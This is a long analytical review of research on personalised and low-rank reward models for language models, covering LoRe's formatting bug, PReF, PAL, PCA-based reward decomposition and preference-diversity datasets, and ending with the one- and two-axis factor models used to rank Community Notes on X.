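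LoRe did worse than the pretrained reward model on Community Alignment. It ranked 99.5% of its training pairs correctly but only 61% of held-out pairs. Its eight basis rewards contain 32,768 parameters, and there were roughly 27,000 training pairs, so it could easily have memorised them. With one basis reward, LoRe nearly matched the pretrained model.

The shared component seems to be real. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 users into two halves and fitted a model to each. The model from one half predicted the other half's choices only 0.2 percentage points less accurately than that half's own model did. The shared taste is harder to describe. It isn't a taste for length, since picking the reply with more words is right only 50.8% of the time. The team also had language models write pairs of answers that differ in one quality, and compared the direction of that difference in the embeddings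 with the population's direction. Confidence, helpfulness and fluency all matched weakly. But the direction for a quality depended on which language model had written the examples, and for repetition two language models gave directions with opposite signs.

### The formatting fault

Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's released code to compare the two methods and found that it stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list. The rejected text therefore reached the frozen model with square brackets and quotation marks around it. A reward model could identify the chosen answer by its lack of brackets, without learning anything about what people like. Testing on held-out pairs didn't expose the problem because the rejected answers in those pairs had brackets too.

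With the fault, held-out accuracy was about 0.98. Eldagla and colleagues then formatted both answers the same way and dropped 151 turns that had no rejected answer. Accuracy fell to about 0.59, the same as the pretrained reward model's.

The fault also made the data look lower-rank than they were. All of LoRe's basis rewards converged on the direction in the embeddings that separates bracketed text from plain text. Anyone counting dimensions in that basis would have found only one, along with nearly perfect held-out accuracy, and might have concluded that people's preferences are extremely simple. Held-out tests protect against fitting noise but not against a false cue that runs through the whole dataset.

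A smaller fault affected the pretrained reward model that LoRe uses as a reference. The code took the model's scoring direction from the wrong layer, which gave this baseline the wrong scores and made an optional penalty pull the basis towards the wrong point.

The fall from 0.98 to 0.59 comes from the re-test's own runs of the code. The 71.0% that Bose and colleagues published for PRISM is a separate figure. Eldagla and colleagues report that the LoRe team, in private correspondence, attributed the difference between the published and re-test accuracies to the preprocessing fault. There doesn't appear to be a revised LoRe paper or a public reply, so we don't know what the corrected figure would be.

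It's also unclear how the fault could have produced 71.0%. If every rejected answer in that run had brackets, accuracy should have been close to 98%. Brackets mark the rejected answer for everybody, so the shared model could have used them just as well as LoRe. The fault makes both published figures unreliable but doesn't explain the gap between them. Without a corrected run, the 8.5-point gap shouldn't count as evidence that a few weights capture people's preferences.

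### Other comparisons on real people

Two other groups have compared LoRe with a shared model. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller language model than the original LoRe work. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used frozen embeddings with 4,096 numbers, as in the original. The table gives accuracy for new users, with 100 training choices per annotator on Reddit TLDR. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models.

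| Data | Comparison by | Shared model | LoRe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| PRISM | Lee and colleagues | 60.2% | 59.7% |
| Reddit TLDR | Bose and colleagues | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit TLDR | Lee and colleagues | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| Reddit TLDR | Xu and colleagues | 64.3% | 68.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Xu and colleagues | 78.1% | 78.4% |

LoRe's lead on PRISM disappears in the second comparison, and its lead on Chatbot Arena is far smaller than the variation between runs. On Reddit TLDR, LoRe leads in all three comparisons. This is the best remaining evidence that its weights capture something about real people, but it is modest. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, the shared model's accuracy varied by 3.8 points from run to run, about as much as LoRe's lead. The test also has only 20 new annotators, and some of the differences between them may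 come from how they understood the task. A model with several basis rewards might also learn the shared component better than a model with one. Giving every user the average weights, as Eldagla and colleagues did, would show how much of the lead comes from personalization.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PRISM, found that fitting a model's weights to each participant raised ratings slightly. About two years after the original study, 530 of its participants talked to four AI models without knowing which was which. The first was a generic model. The second had further training on all participants' pooled preferences, and the third had similar training plus weights fitted to the individual participant. The fourth had a written description of the participant in its instructions, and people liked it least. On a 100-point scale, the pooled training raised ratings by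 4.3 points over the generic model, and the version with personal weights was rated another 1.5 points higher.

About a quarter of the improvement came with the personal weights, and the rest came from learning what people like in general. The personal share could be smaller, because no participant tried a model fitted to somebody else, and the two training methods also differed in other ways. But the weights were two years old, which may have made them less useful.

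The same experiment gives a rough idea of how noisy people's judgments are. Participants rated and ranked the four models after each conversation, and the model they ranked first was the one they had rated highest in only 68.8% of cases, even though they made the two judgments within a few minutes of each other.

### Planted preferences

A method may find no individual differences because there are none or because it can't detect them. Eldagla and colleagues addressed this by planting known preferences in data and checking whether their method recovered them.

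They first built 60 synthetic people, each of whom liked some of ten qualities in an answer and disliked others. All 60 judged the same 1,200 answers. If each person had judged answers written specially for them, a shared model could have succeeded by learning to spot those answers. In 37% of the pairs, at least two people wanted opposite answers, so no single set of scores could fit everyone. On held-out pairs, a shared direction was right 52% of the time, and a person's own fitted direction was right 91% of the time. Averaged over four runs, people's own directions beat other people's by 40 percentage points, compared with about zero on the real data.

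This control also confirmed the difference between signed and non-negative weights. With one basis reward, LoRe was right 51% of the time, because it had to give everyone the same scores. Reward Basis Decomposition reached 89% with one basis reward, and LoRe needed two to match it.

The other control used real PRISM embeddings with about 15 pairs per person. Eldagla and colleagues picked a direction in the embeddings, removed whatever preference people already had along it, and added an artificial preference that pointed one way for half the people and the opposite way for the rest. Held-out accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so about 15 choices can be enough to detect an individual preference.

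However, these planted preferences were very strong. Even the weakest was half as large as the typical difference between two answers' embeddings. If that difference were spread evenly over 4,096 directions, each direction would get 1/64 of it, so the weakest planted preference would be 32 times the usual size along its direction. This comparison is rough because real embeddings aren't spread evenly. Each planted preference also pointed the same way in every choice a person made, whereas real people are less consistent.

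Weak preferences are much harder to detect. Suppose some trait raises the gap between two answers' scores by 0.2 for half the population and lowers it by 0.2 for the other half. If the answers are otherwise equal, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that people pick the answer that suits them 55% of the time. It takes about 270 such choices to put a person in the correct half 95% of the time. The median user in the Community Alignment test had 225 choices in total, across many topics.

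Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't rule out weaker preferences, or preferences that the embeddings represent differently. They used one frozen reward model throughout, and PRISM had little data per person. Even under the favourable conditions of the synthetic population, the method matched only about half of the people to their own planted preferences.

The form of the model may matter as much as the amount of data. Someone might want blunt answers about code and gentle ones about illness. A linear model gives that person a single weight for bluntness, so the two preferences would cancel out and the model would predict their choices no better than the population term does. The frozen model could also be a problem, because training it to predict what people in general prefer did little to make it represent what they disagree about.

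### What the null result says about rank

The re-test doesn't establish that preferences have very low rank. One shared set of scores did as well as a model with 20 basis rewards and personal weights, but the result would be the same whether everyone had the same preferences or everyone differed in a thousand unrelated ways. In the second case, the model would miss the differences because they are too many to represent with a few weights or learn from a few hundred choices.

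Repeating questions would help to tell these apart by showing how much stable preference the shared scores miss. Neither PRISM nor Community Alignment has an established noise ceiling for this kind of model. If people in Community Alignment were as consistent as those in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, who repeated 68% of their choices, the ceiling would be between 68% and 80%. The shared component reaches 67%, so modeling individual preferences could add 1 to 13 points.

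Too little data per person probably doesn't fully explain the null result. The average Netflix customer rated 209 films, close to the 225 choices of the median user in the re-test, and personal factors clearly improved predictions of Netflix ratings. But a star rating carries more information than a choice between two answers. Netflix also had 480,000 customers with many films in common, whereas the re-test had only 200 users from whom to learn how people differ.

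## Other factorised reward models and the data they learn from

Like LoRe, the reward models PReF, PAL and Decomposed Reward Models describe each person by a few numbers. None of them uses LoRe's faulty code, so they could provide separate evidence for compact value models. But their developers tested them mostly on simulated users or made-up preferences.

### PReF

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* introduces PReF, which combines base rewards much as LoRe does but allows negative weights. PReF also chooses which questions to ask a new person. After each answer, it re-estimates the person's weights, then picks the comparison for which the weights that are still plausible give the most different predictions. For example, if the weight on length is already fairly certain and the weight on formality isn't, it might offer two answers of similar length, one formal and one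 casual. With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, simulated the users by choosing between answers while playing a person with two given traits, such as a preference for concise and formal answers. Seven pairs of opposite traits gave 84 users. If GPT-4o scores each trait separately and adds the results, the table of scores has a rank of at most seven by construction.

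For a second test, the developers took the profiles of PRISM's 1,500 participants and had GPT-4o guess what each would choose. They couldn't use the participants' real choices, because PReF needs several people to judge the same pair of answers, and PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts. With 40 choices from each simulated user, accuracy rose little beyond six base rewards. Six is therefore a count of the dimensions of GPT-4o's guesses rather than of human preference. The guesses may well be simpler than the participants' own choices, because GPT-4o had only a short profile of each person to go on.

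PReF clearly beat a shared reward model on both sets of simulated users, but its only test on real people did not compare it with a shared model. The 28 volunteers were graduate students and postdocs at Harvard and MIT. Each made 15 choices to set their weights, then 15 more between GPT-4o's ordinary answer and a personalised revision of it. They chose the revision 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

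To personalise an answer, the developers had GPT-4o produce many revisions with random traits and took the one that scored highest under the volunteer's weights. Some traits, such as being more engaging, may appeal to nearly everybody, so the average person's weights might have picked a good revision too. The developers could have measured how much the personal weights mattered by also showing volunteers some revisions picked with another person's weights.

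### PAL

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe a person by an ideal point, which is the location of that person's perfect answer in a space of possible answers. The closer an answer is to the ideal point, the higher its score:

$$s_i(x) = -\lVert f(x) - f(a_i)\rVert^2, \qquad a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,p_k$$

Here $f$ maps answers into the space, and the prototypes $p_1$ to $p_K$ are a set of ideal points common to all people. A person's ideal point $a_i$ is a weighted average of the prototypes. As in LoRe, the weights can't be negative and sum to one. A second version of PAL lets the ideal point depend on the prompt.

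Suppose answers differ only in length, and the two prototypes are at 50 and 250 words. Someone with weights of ¾ and ¼ has an ideal length of 100 words. PAL predicts that this person prefers a 120-word answer to either a 60-word or a 200-word one. A model with a single weight on length couldn't predict this, because it scores longer answers as either always better or always worse.

An ideal-point model is still a factor model. In one dimension, a person with ideal $a$ gives an answer at $x$ the score $-(x-a)^2 = -x^2 + 2ax - a^2$. The $-x^2$ term is the same for everyone, and the $-a^2$ term is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which answer the person chooses. The person's ideal affects the choice only through $2ax$, a user weight multiplied by an item score. One number per person can therefore describe a taste for moderate amounts, provided that the scores shared by everyone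 include the squared term.

Chen and colleagues prove that the number of choices needed from each person grows with the number of prototypes and not with the length of the embedding. Their proof requires the number of people to grow with the square of that length. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, as in LoRe, that is about 17 million people, ignoring constants. Fewer may be enough in practice, but each person's description can be learned from a few choices only after a great many other people have supplied the data for the shared part. The proof also assumes that people are mixtures of a few prototypes.

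PAL's most impressive results come from two tests in which the researchers built in a single difference between two groups of users. In the version of Reddit TLDR that Chen and colleagues used, most users always prefer the longer summary and a minority always prefer the shorter one. With ten choices from each new user, PAL was right 91.6% of the time and a model shared by all users 55.4%. The team also tinted pairs of AI-generated pictures and made one group of users prefer red and the other blue. PAL was right 95.2% of the time on these and the shared model 75.4%.

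The test on real people used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of users' choices between AI-generated pictures. On pairs that hadn't leaked into the training data, PAL reached 70.5% and PickScore, an earlier shared reward model, 68.0%. But Chen and colleagues report that PAL also beat the earlier models with only one prototype, which gives everybody the same scores, so the improvement doesn't show any benefit from personalisation. They suspect the data is the reason, because such projects often give people strict rules for judging and monitor their work, and a few users supply much of the data. Following the same rules makes people agree more than they would if they followed their own taste.

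### Decomposed Reward Models

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, use 550,000 pairs of answers, some labelled by people and some by GPT models, and ignore who made each choice. For each pair, they subtract the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen one's. They then use principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions that account for the most variation in these differences. Each direction becomes a reward model. For a new user, the method gives more weight to the directions that best fit a few of that user's choices.

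The directions describe how responses differ, which may be unrelated to how people differ. Suppose the two responses in each pair differ by four units in length, in either direction, and by one unit in formality. Nobody cares about length, but half the people want formal responses and half want casual ones. If the two differences are uncorrelated, length accounts for 16/17 of the variance, or 94%, and becomes the first component. Formality, the only thing people disagree about, accounts for 6%. Even if everyone had identical tastes, the analysis would produce many components, because the responses would still differ in many ways.

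The annotators' choices hardly affect the components. If $z$ is the difference between the two embeddings, the components come from the average of $zz^\top$. Reversing a choice turns $z$ into $-z$, which leaves $zz^\top$ unchanged. Annotators who chose at random would therefore produce the same components, apart from a correction for the average difference. To find the dimensions on which people differ, one would have to know who made each choice, estimate each person's weights and analyse how those weights vary.

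The tests also used stand-ins for people. Luo and colleagues treated each category in a benchmark, such as humour or scientific rigour, as a user with distinct preferences. The table shows average accuracy over five categories after adapting to five pairs from each. The random directions are unrelated to preferences, and the table reports results for the better of two ways of drawing them.

| Source of embeddings | One shared direction | 100 random directions | 100 principal components |
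| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B reward model | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama3-8B reward model | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |

Random directions achieve 72% of the improvement with the smaller model and 36% with the larger one. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having many directions to choose from and a few examples of what the category rewards. The principal components add to this benefit, but the tests don't show whether they would help predict one person's preferences.

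### Reasons for assuming low rank

The tests on real people are weak, but the PReF paper supports its low-rank assumption by citing a 2011 study that found five factors in musical taste. This is at least evidence about people, but music is another consumer taste, so the study can't show that values are also low-rank.

In *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Lee, Sun and Liu (2024) multiply a list of facts about a person, such as age and education, by a table of parameters, which they require to have low rank, and then by an answer's embedding. In the current version of the paper, they say that empirical findings suggest a small number of latent factors often govern variation in human preferences. They cite four works for this, including LoRe and the 2021 paper that introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method for fine-tuning language models by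 training a small number of parameters.

A language model contains large tables of numbers, and ordinary training can change every entry. LoRA leaves a table as it is and adds the product of two thin ones. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, a full update has about 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-8 update has only 65,536. LoRA works well, which suggests that a simple change to a model is often enough to teach it a new task. It has nothing to do with differences between people, because the rows and columns of the table stand for the model's internal units rather than people and items.

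Neither kind of low rank implies the other. A thousand people could each need a different rank-one update to the model, and if those updates all pointed in unrelated directions, the people would differ along a thousand dimensions. Conversely, people could differ along only one dimension, but moving the model along it could require a high-rank update to all its weights.

*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also takes its low-rank assumption from LoRA. Each person gets an update to the reward model that is the product of a thin table shared by everyone and a thin personal one. With rank 8 and 4,096 columns, the personal table would have 32,768 numbers, so the low rank doesn't make a person's description short. The method beat a shared model on real annotators' choices in Reddit TLDR. On the larger of two language models, it reached 74.65%,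 compared with 73.25% for an earlier personalised method. But the test had only five annotators, with 5,373 training comparisons each, so it shows that some individual differences exist but not that an assistant could learn them quickly.

Lee, Sun and Liu also cite a 2024 paper on learning from people with different preferences. Liu and colleagues say it assumes that everyone's rewards share a common representation. A paper that assumes shared structure can't also serve as evidence for it, and in this case each successive citation provides less empirical support.

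Lee, Sun and Liu simulated their users and built the parameter table to have low rank, so their experiments can't show whether human preferences have low-rank structure. Their method's advantage in the simulations was largest when the true rank was one and shrank as the rank rose to five.

### When all the answers are alike

The data themselves could also fail to show how people differ. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and showed each participant 20 of them. For each prompt, participants chose between four answers: an ordinary one from the language model Llama, two curated to express opposite values, and one curated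 to be balanced. Most of the prompts concerned two axes from international value surveys, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression.

In every country, people's average choices spread over all four combinations of values, with most people near the middle. Then 21 language models answered the same prompts freely in English, and GPT-4o classified their answers. Nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive quarter. Only 41% of participants' scores were at or above the lowest model scores on both axes. This pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models leaned towards traditional and survival values.

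The evidence that the models are uniform is stronger than the evidence that the people vary. If the prompts were split equally between the two axes, each participant saw about seven per axis. Someone who picked at random among the three curated answers would average near the middle, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so random picking would also scatter people over all four quarters. To measure how much of the spread reflects lasting values, one could check how well a person's choices on half of the prompts predict their choices on the other half.

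Choices between similar options reveal little disagreement, because a person's position on a dimension affects a choice only if the options' loadings differ. In the toy table, Ines is at −1 and Ruth is at 1. If two otherwise equally good options have loadings that differ by 2, each woman picks the one that suits her 88% of the time, and three such choices show which side a person is on with 96% accuracy. If the loadings differ by 0.1, each picks it 52.5% of the time, and reaching 95% accuracy takes about 1,080 choices. Anyone who analysed a few dozen of those choices would conclude that the dimension doesn't exist, and held-out choices between equally similar options would seem to confirm it.

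Most preference datasets collect their options by running one model several times or several models once each. Zhang and colleagues found that, on average, four answers from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. To fix this, they had one model write all four answers together and told it that the answers should "represent diverse values", which raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

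The team also tested whether more varied answers help a model learn. They took PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o choose whichever answer better expressed a given value, such as traditionalism, so the preference was consistent by design. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers expressed the value barely more often than before. Models fine-tuned on the more varied answers beat the originals about 70–90% of the time. Even a strong, consistent preference can therefore be nearly undetectable in PRISM, which may partly explain why the LoRe re-test found no individual differences there.

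The same explanation works less well for the re-test's main dataset, Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected using their remedy. Its 233,319 comparisons come from 3,603 annotators whom the team hired separately, not from the 15,000 survey participants. For the opening prompt of each conversation, three of the four answers came from an instruction to give varied responses. The remedy is only partial, since many sets of answers still lack a traditional option and the instruction doesn't mention any particular value. Still, the options were more varied than usual, and the re-test found no benefit from personal weights.

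### Pairs written for one person

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, go further and use pairs of answers that differ mainly in how well they suit one person. They started from 2,830 questions by different people, each with a list of points the asker wanted covered. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that covered the points and one that avoided them. Human judges rated how well the answers met the asker's wishes on a five-point scale, giving about 4.9 to those that covered the points and about 1.5 to those that avoided them. They rated both kinds highly for accuracy and relevance, although the answers that avoided the points scored somewhat lower.

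This is a favourable test for personalisation, and some personalised models did better than an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. GPO and VPL are earlier methods for learning the preferences of groups or individuals, and SynthesizeMe writes a description of the user.

| Reward model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| GPO | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
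| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| SynthesizeMe | 60.0% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| PAL | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, without a profile | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |

GPO and VPL lead the ordinary model by 6 to 10 points in two of the three subjects. PAL, which did well with planted preferences, does no better than guessing. All of the personalised models fall well short of Gemini-3-Flash, a general language model that had no information about the asker. Ma and colleagues think that models without a profile can beat guessing here because what one person wants partly overlaps with what most people want. They also report that adding a person's history to the input of a standard reward model makes the model less accurate, because it wasn't trained with such information.

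Personal information can improve predictions, but the evidence here is mixed and is little help in determining rank. Each person asked only one question, so the benchmark can't test whether weights learned from some of a person's choices predict their other choices. The points people wanted covered also reflect their circumstances and interests more than their values.

### Telling lasting disagreement from noise

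Even with varied options, pairwise choices can reveal lasting disagreement only if the data link several choices to the same person. Suppose half the population picks the formal answer 90% of the time and the other half picks it 10% of the time. With one choice from each person, the formal answer wins 50% of the time, just as it would if everyone tossed a coin, so no amount of such data can distinguish the two cases. This is a further problem for methods like Decomposed Reward Models, which pool choices without recording who made them.

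Two choices from each person, even about different pairs, are enough to distinguish disagreement about formality from random choice. If each person chooses their preferred style 90% of the time, and that taste carries over from one pair to another, they make the same kind of choice twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. People who choose at random do so half the time. With enough people, the disagreement is detectable from the gap between 82% and 50%, even though two choices provide little information about any one person.

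This works only for disagreement that follows a latent dimension. Suppose people are just as consistent about each pair, but their preference on one pair is unrelated to their preference on the next. Their choices on two different pairs would then match 50% of the time, as if they had tossed coins, but their choices on the same pair asked twice would match 82% of the time. As in the policy surveys, only repeated questions can distinguish these preferences from random choices, and a dataset without repeats can make people seem both simpler and less consistent than they are.

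Comparing different pairs also requires matching the options in one pair to the options in the other. In PRISM, only the embeddings can provide this match. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, so researchers can look for shared dimensions directly in people's choices.

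## Ratings of Community Notes on X

In X's Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A typical note gets a few dozen ratings, which provides the overlap between people's ratings that most collections of AI answers lack. The notes are also more closely related to people's values than films are. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* that 76.6% of the ratings concerned political content.

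### How X decides which notes to publish

If X simply counted votes, the larger political side could publish whatever notes it liked. X instead tries to publish notes that people with opposing views both find helpful, which is known as bridging. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original method, which they developed at Twitter before it became X. In the current version, a helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The model predicts the rating that person $u$ gives note $n$:

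$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

This is the factor model used for film ratings, but with a single factor. The term $\mu$ is a common baseline, $i_u$ is the rater's leniency, and $i_n$ is how helpful people find the note whatever their viewpoint. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on one viewpoint axis. People on the note's side of zero tend to rate it higher than people on the other side do.

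X shows everyone the same notes and chooses them mainly by $i_n$, whereas a recommender system would use the whole prediction to choose different notes for different readers. X estimates individual differences to remove their influence.

Suppose every rater is at 1 or −1 on the axis, and $\mu + i_u$ is 0.4 for all of them. Both sides give note A an average of 0.9, so its intercept $i_n$ is 0.5 and its factor $f_n$ is 0. One side gives note B an average of 1 and the other gives it 0.2, so its intercept is 0.2 and its factor is 0.4. If nine out of ten of B's raters come from the side that likes it, its overall average is 0.92, slightly higher than A's, but its intercept is still much lower. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X's core rule requires an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, along with some other conditions. A meets both of these requirements,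 but B's intercept is too low.

X also penalises large intercepts five times as heavily as large factors. This matters most when only one side has rated a note. If all the raters have a factor of 1 and their ratings are 0.6 higher than $\mu + i_u$, the note's intercept and factor have to add up to 0.6. The split with the lowest penalty is 0.1 for the intercept and 0.5 for the factor, so high ratings from one side alone do little to get a note published.

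The penalty also makes it harder for notes with few ratings to reach a high intercept. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as adding about nine neutral ratings to every note, much like the 25 that Koren's formula adds for films. To reach an intercept of 0.40, a note with nine actual ratings needs them to average 0.80 above what the model's other terms predict, while a note with a hundred needs an average of 0.44 above.

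The intercept seems to capture a sense of what is helpful that people outside the programme share too. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users who weren't contributors. Democrats rated notes chosen by intercept about three percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful.

### How many axes the ratings support

Wojcik and colleagues used one axis because they had only 124,241 usable ratings and a second axis reduced the held-out error by only 4%. They expected to add more axes as the data grew. By 2026 the public data was more than a thousand times larger, but X's scoring models still used a single viewpoint number for each person.

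Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, tested whether a single axis is enough to predict ratings. Their main fit used 212.9 million ratings that 1.07 million people gave to 2.33 million notes, from X's June 2026 data release. They counted the axes by hiding 2% of the ratings and predicting them from the rest. X then replaced its public data with a smaller release, so the full comparison uses 55.7 million ratings from July. The table gives the error (RMSE) on the hidden ratings.

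| Viewpoint axes | July data | June data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.3771 | 0.3759 |
| One | 0.3085 | 0.2936 |
| Two | 0.2899 | 0.2784 |
| Three | 0.2892 | not completed |

On the July data, the model with no axes has a squared error of 0.142. The first axis removes 33% of it, the second another 8% and the third about 0.3%. On the Netflix data, 200 factors removed just 15% of the squared error that the changing averages left. Judgements of contested notes therefore compress much more strongly than tastes in films. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the second axis helped in all five random splits of the data, but they leave open whether the third is real.

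Two axes leave a squared error of 0.084. Some of this could be idiosyncratic preference. We can't measure how much comes from people rating inconsistently, because the table has only one rating per person and note, but we can calculate how consistent people would be if all of it did. If someone calls a note helpful with probability $p$, even a perfect model has an average squared error of $p(1-p)$, and two independent ratings by that person differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. An unavoidable error of 0.084 would therefore mean that people repeat about 83% of their ratings (ignoring the 3% or so that are "somewhat helpful").

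If people gave the same note the same rating exactly 83% of the time, the two-axis model would already capture everything predictable. If they did so 95% of the time, the unavoidable error would be 0.025, and the two axes would capture only half of the predictable variation that the averages miss. Asking a few thousand raters to judge the same notes again would show which figure is closer to the actual rate.

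### A second axis made of noise

*Two Fault Lines* also shows that an axis's share of the variance in notes' fitted positions, a common measure of its importance, can mislead. Andreou and Sirivianos kept the record of who had rated which note but shuffled the ratings among those pairs, which removed any real connection between people's viewpoints and their ratings. They then fitted a model with two axes. As expected, it predicted hidden ratings no better than a model with no axes, but each axis still accounted for about half of the variance in the notes' fitted positions.

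These shares describe only how the fitted positions spread out over the available axes, so they add up to 100% even when the positions are meaningless. Noise has no preferred direction, so two axes fitted to it will take about half each. The split on the real June data wasn't very different, at 57% to 43%. With three axes on the July data, the shares were 36%, 33% and 31%. The third axis had nearly as large a share as the first, although it hardly improves predictions.

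The shuffling destroys both axes, so this test alone can't show that two are needed to describe the real data. The evidence for the second axis is that adding it improves the model's predictions of hidden ratings in the real data but not in noise.

### Predicting ratings on topics left out of the fit

Even that improvement doesn't show that the second axis reflects a general viewpoint. The hidden ratings were spread across the whole table, so the model could learn from the same person's ratings of other notes on the same topic. An axis that recorded only people's opinions about vaccines would help to predict their other ratings of vaccine notes, even though an assistant couldn't use it to predict their views on anything else.

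Andreou and Sirivianos therefore used keywords to sort notes into ten topics and left out the two furthest out on the second axis, COVID and Ukraine. They learned each rater's position on both axes from 45.9 million ratings on the other eight topics, then held those positions fixed. For each omitted topic, they used half of the ratings to place the notes and predicted the other half.

Two raters might have the same position on the first axis but opposite positions on the second, which the model has learned from their ratings of notes about subjects such as guns and climate. If the first half of a vaccine note's ratings shows that people high on the second axis like it, the model predicts that the rater high on that axis will find the note more helpful than the other rater will. It makes this prediction without having used either person's ratings of COVID notes to place them.

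| Topic left out | No axes | First axis | Both axes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COVID and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 |

The raters' positions carried over well. With second-axis positions shuffled among raters, the second axis made predictions slightly worse instead of better, so the improvement depends on each person having their own position. An axis that recorded only how controversial a note is couldn't produce the improvement either, because the model has to predict who will like the note, not just that people will disagree. This carryover is much stronger evidence of a general viewpoint than a good fit is, and the task resembles that of an assistant that learns about someone in one area and advises them in another.

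The keyword sorting put each note in the first topic it matched, so a Ukraine note that mentioned a president counted as an elections note. Some notes about Zelensky and Putin therefore probably stayed in the training data, which weakens the result somewhat.

The other problem is how to divide the improvement between the two axes. The axes can rotate freely, as in other factor models, and in this fit the positions were spread almost equally in every direction, so the data barely determine which direction comes first. Some of the second axis's improvement could be left–right disagreement that the first axis didn't capture. It would be fairer to compare the two-axis model with a one-axis model fitted from scratch to the same eight topics. This problem doesn't affect the total improvement from using both axes.

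The test also carries over only people's positions, so the model still needed other people's ratings to place each COVID or Ukraine note. An assistant facing a new kind of decision would likewise need other people's judgements of the options, or a way to work out the options' scores from descriptions of them.

### What the axes mean

Good outside evidence indicates that the first axis is mainly political. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated people's politics from which members of parliament they followed on X, then compared these estimates with the axis from X's model. The two agreed fairly well in all 13 countries in the study. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other.

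Andreou and Sirivianos call the second axis "institutional trust", meaning trust in bodies such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. They base the name mostly on the order of the topics. Notes about Ukraine and COVID lie furthest from the centre of the axis, while notes about cryptocurrency and immigration lie close to it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's work gives this interpretation some indirect support. They found that X's single axis also reflected attitudes to elites in some countries, including Japan and Brazil, and a model with only one axis might well combine the first and second axes.

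But nobody asked the raters how much they trust institutions. The transfer test doesn't help identify the axis, because the second axis in that fit correlated equally weakly with both axes of the main fit (an absolute correlation of 0.26 with each). Andreou and Sirivianos stress that they have shown that a second dimension carries over between topics, not that it is institutional trust.

The second axis might partly reflect how lenient a rater is, or it might capture a nonlinear effect of politics, such as moderates liking notes that both extremes dislike. Among people with at least 50 ratings, these two factors together account for 9.6% of the variation in second-axis positions. Groups that X assigns by country, region or language account for 7.1%. None of these factors explains most of the variation, but some of what looks like a difference in values may reflect where people live.

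The name given to the axis matters if an assistant uses the axis to explain a person's values to them or to guess how they feel about a doctor's advice, but it makes no difference when predicting ratings.

### What a single axis hides

Suppose raters are either on the left or on the right and either trust or distrust institutions, with all four combinations equally common. Everyone who trusts institutions rates a note 1, and everyone who distrusts them rates it 0. The average rating is then 0.5 on both the left and the right. On a political axis, the note looks the same as one that everybody finds mediocre, even though half of the raters like it very much and the other half reject it.

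To look for such notes in the real data, Andreou and Sirivianos took the fifth of notes that divided raters least on the first axis, kept those with at least 100 ratings, and sorted them into five groups by distance from zero on the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the notes in the group nearest zero and 11.7% of those in the group furthest away. The minimum matters because notes far out on the second axis get about half as many ratings, and X rarely publishes notes with few ratings. Without the minimum, the shares are 45.8% and 2.7%, a proportionally larger contrast.

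The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that X's use of one axis keeps these notes from being published. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the same ratings with one axis and with two, and the notes' average intercept fell similarly from the nearest group to the furthest, from 0.79 to 0.58 with one axis and from 0.80 to 0.56 with two. (These are on a different scale from X's threshold of 0.40.) A two-axis version of X's current rule would therefore also reject these notes, some of which may simply be less helpful.

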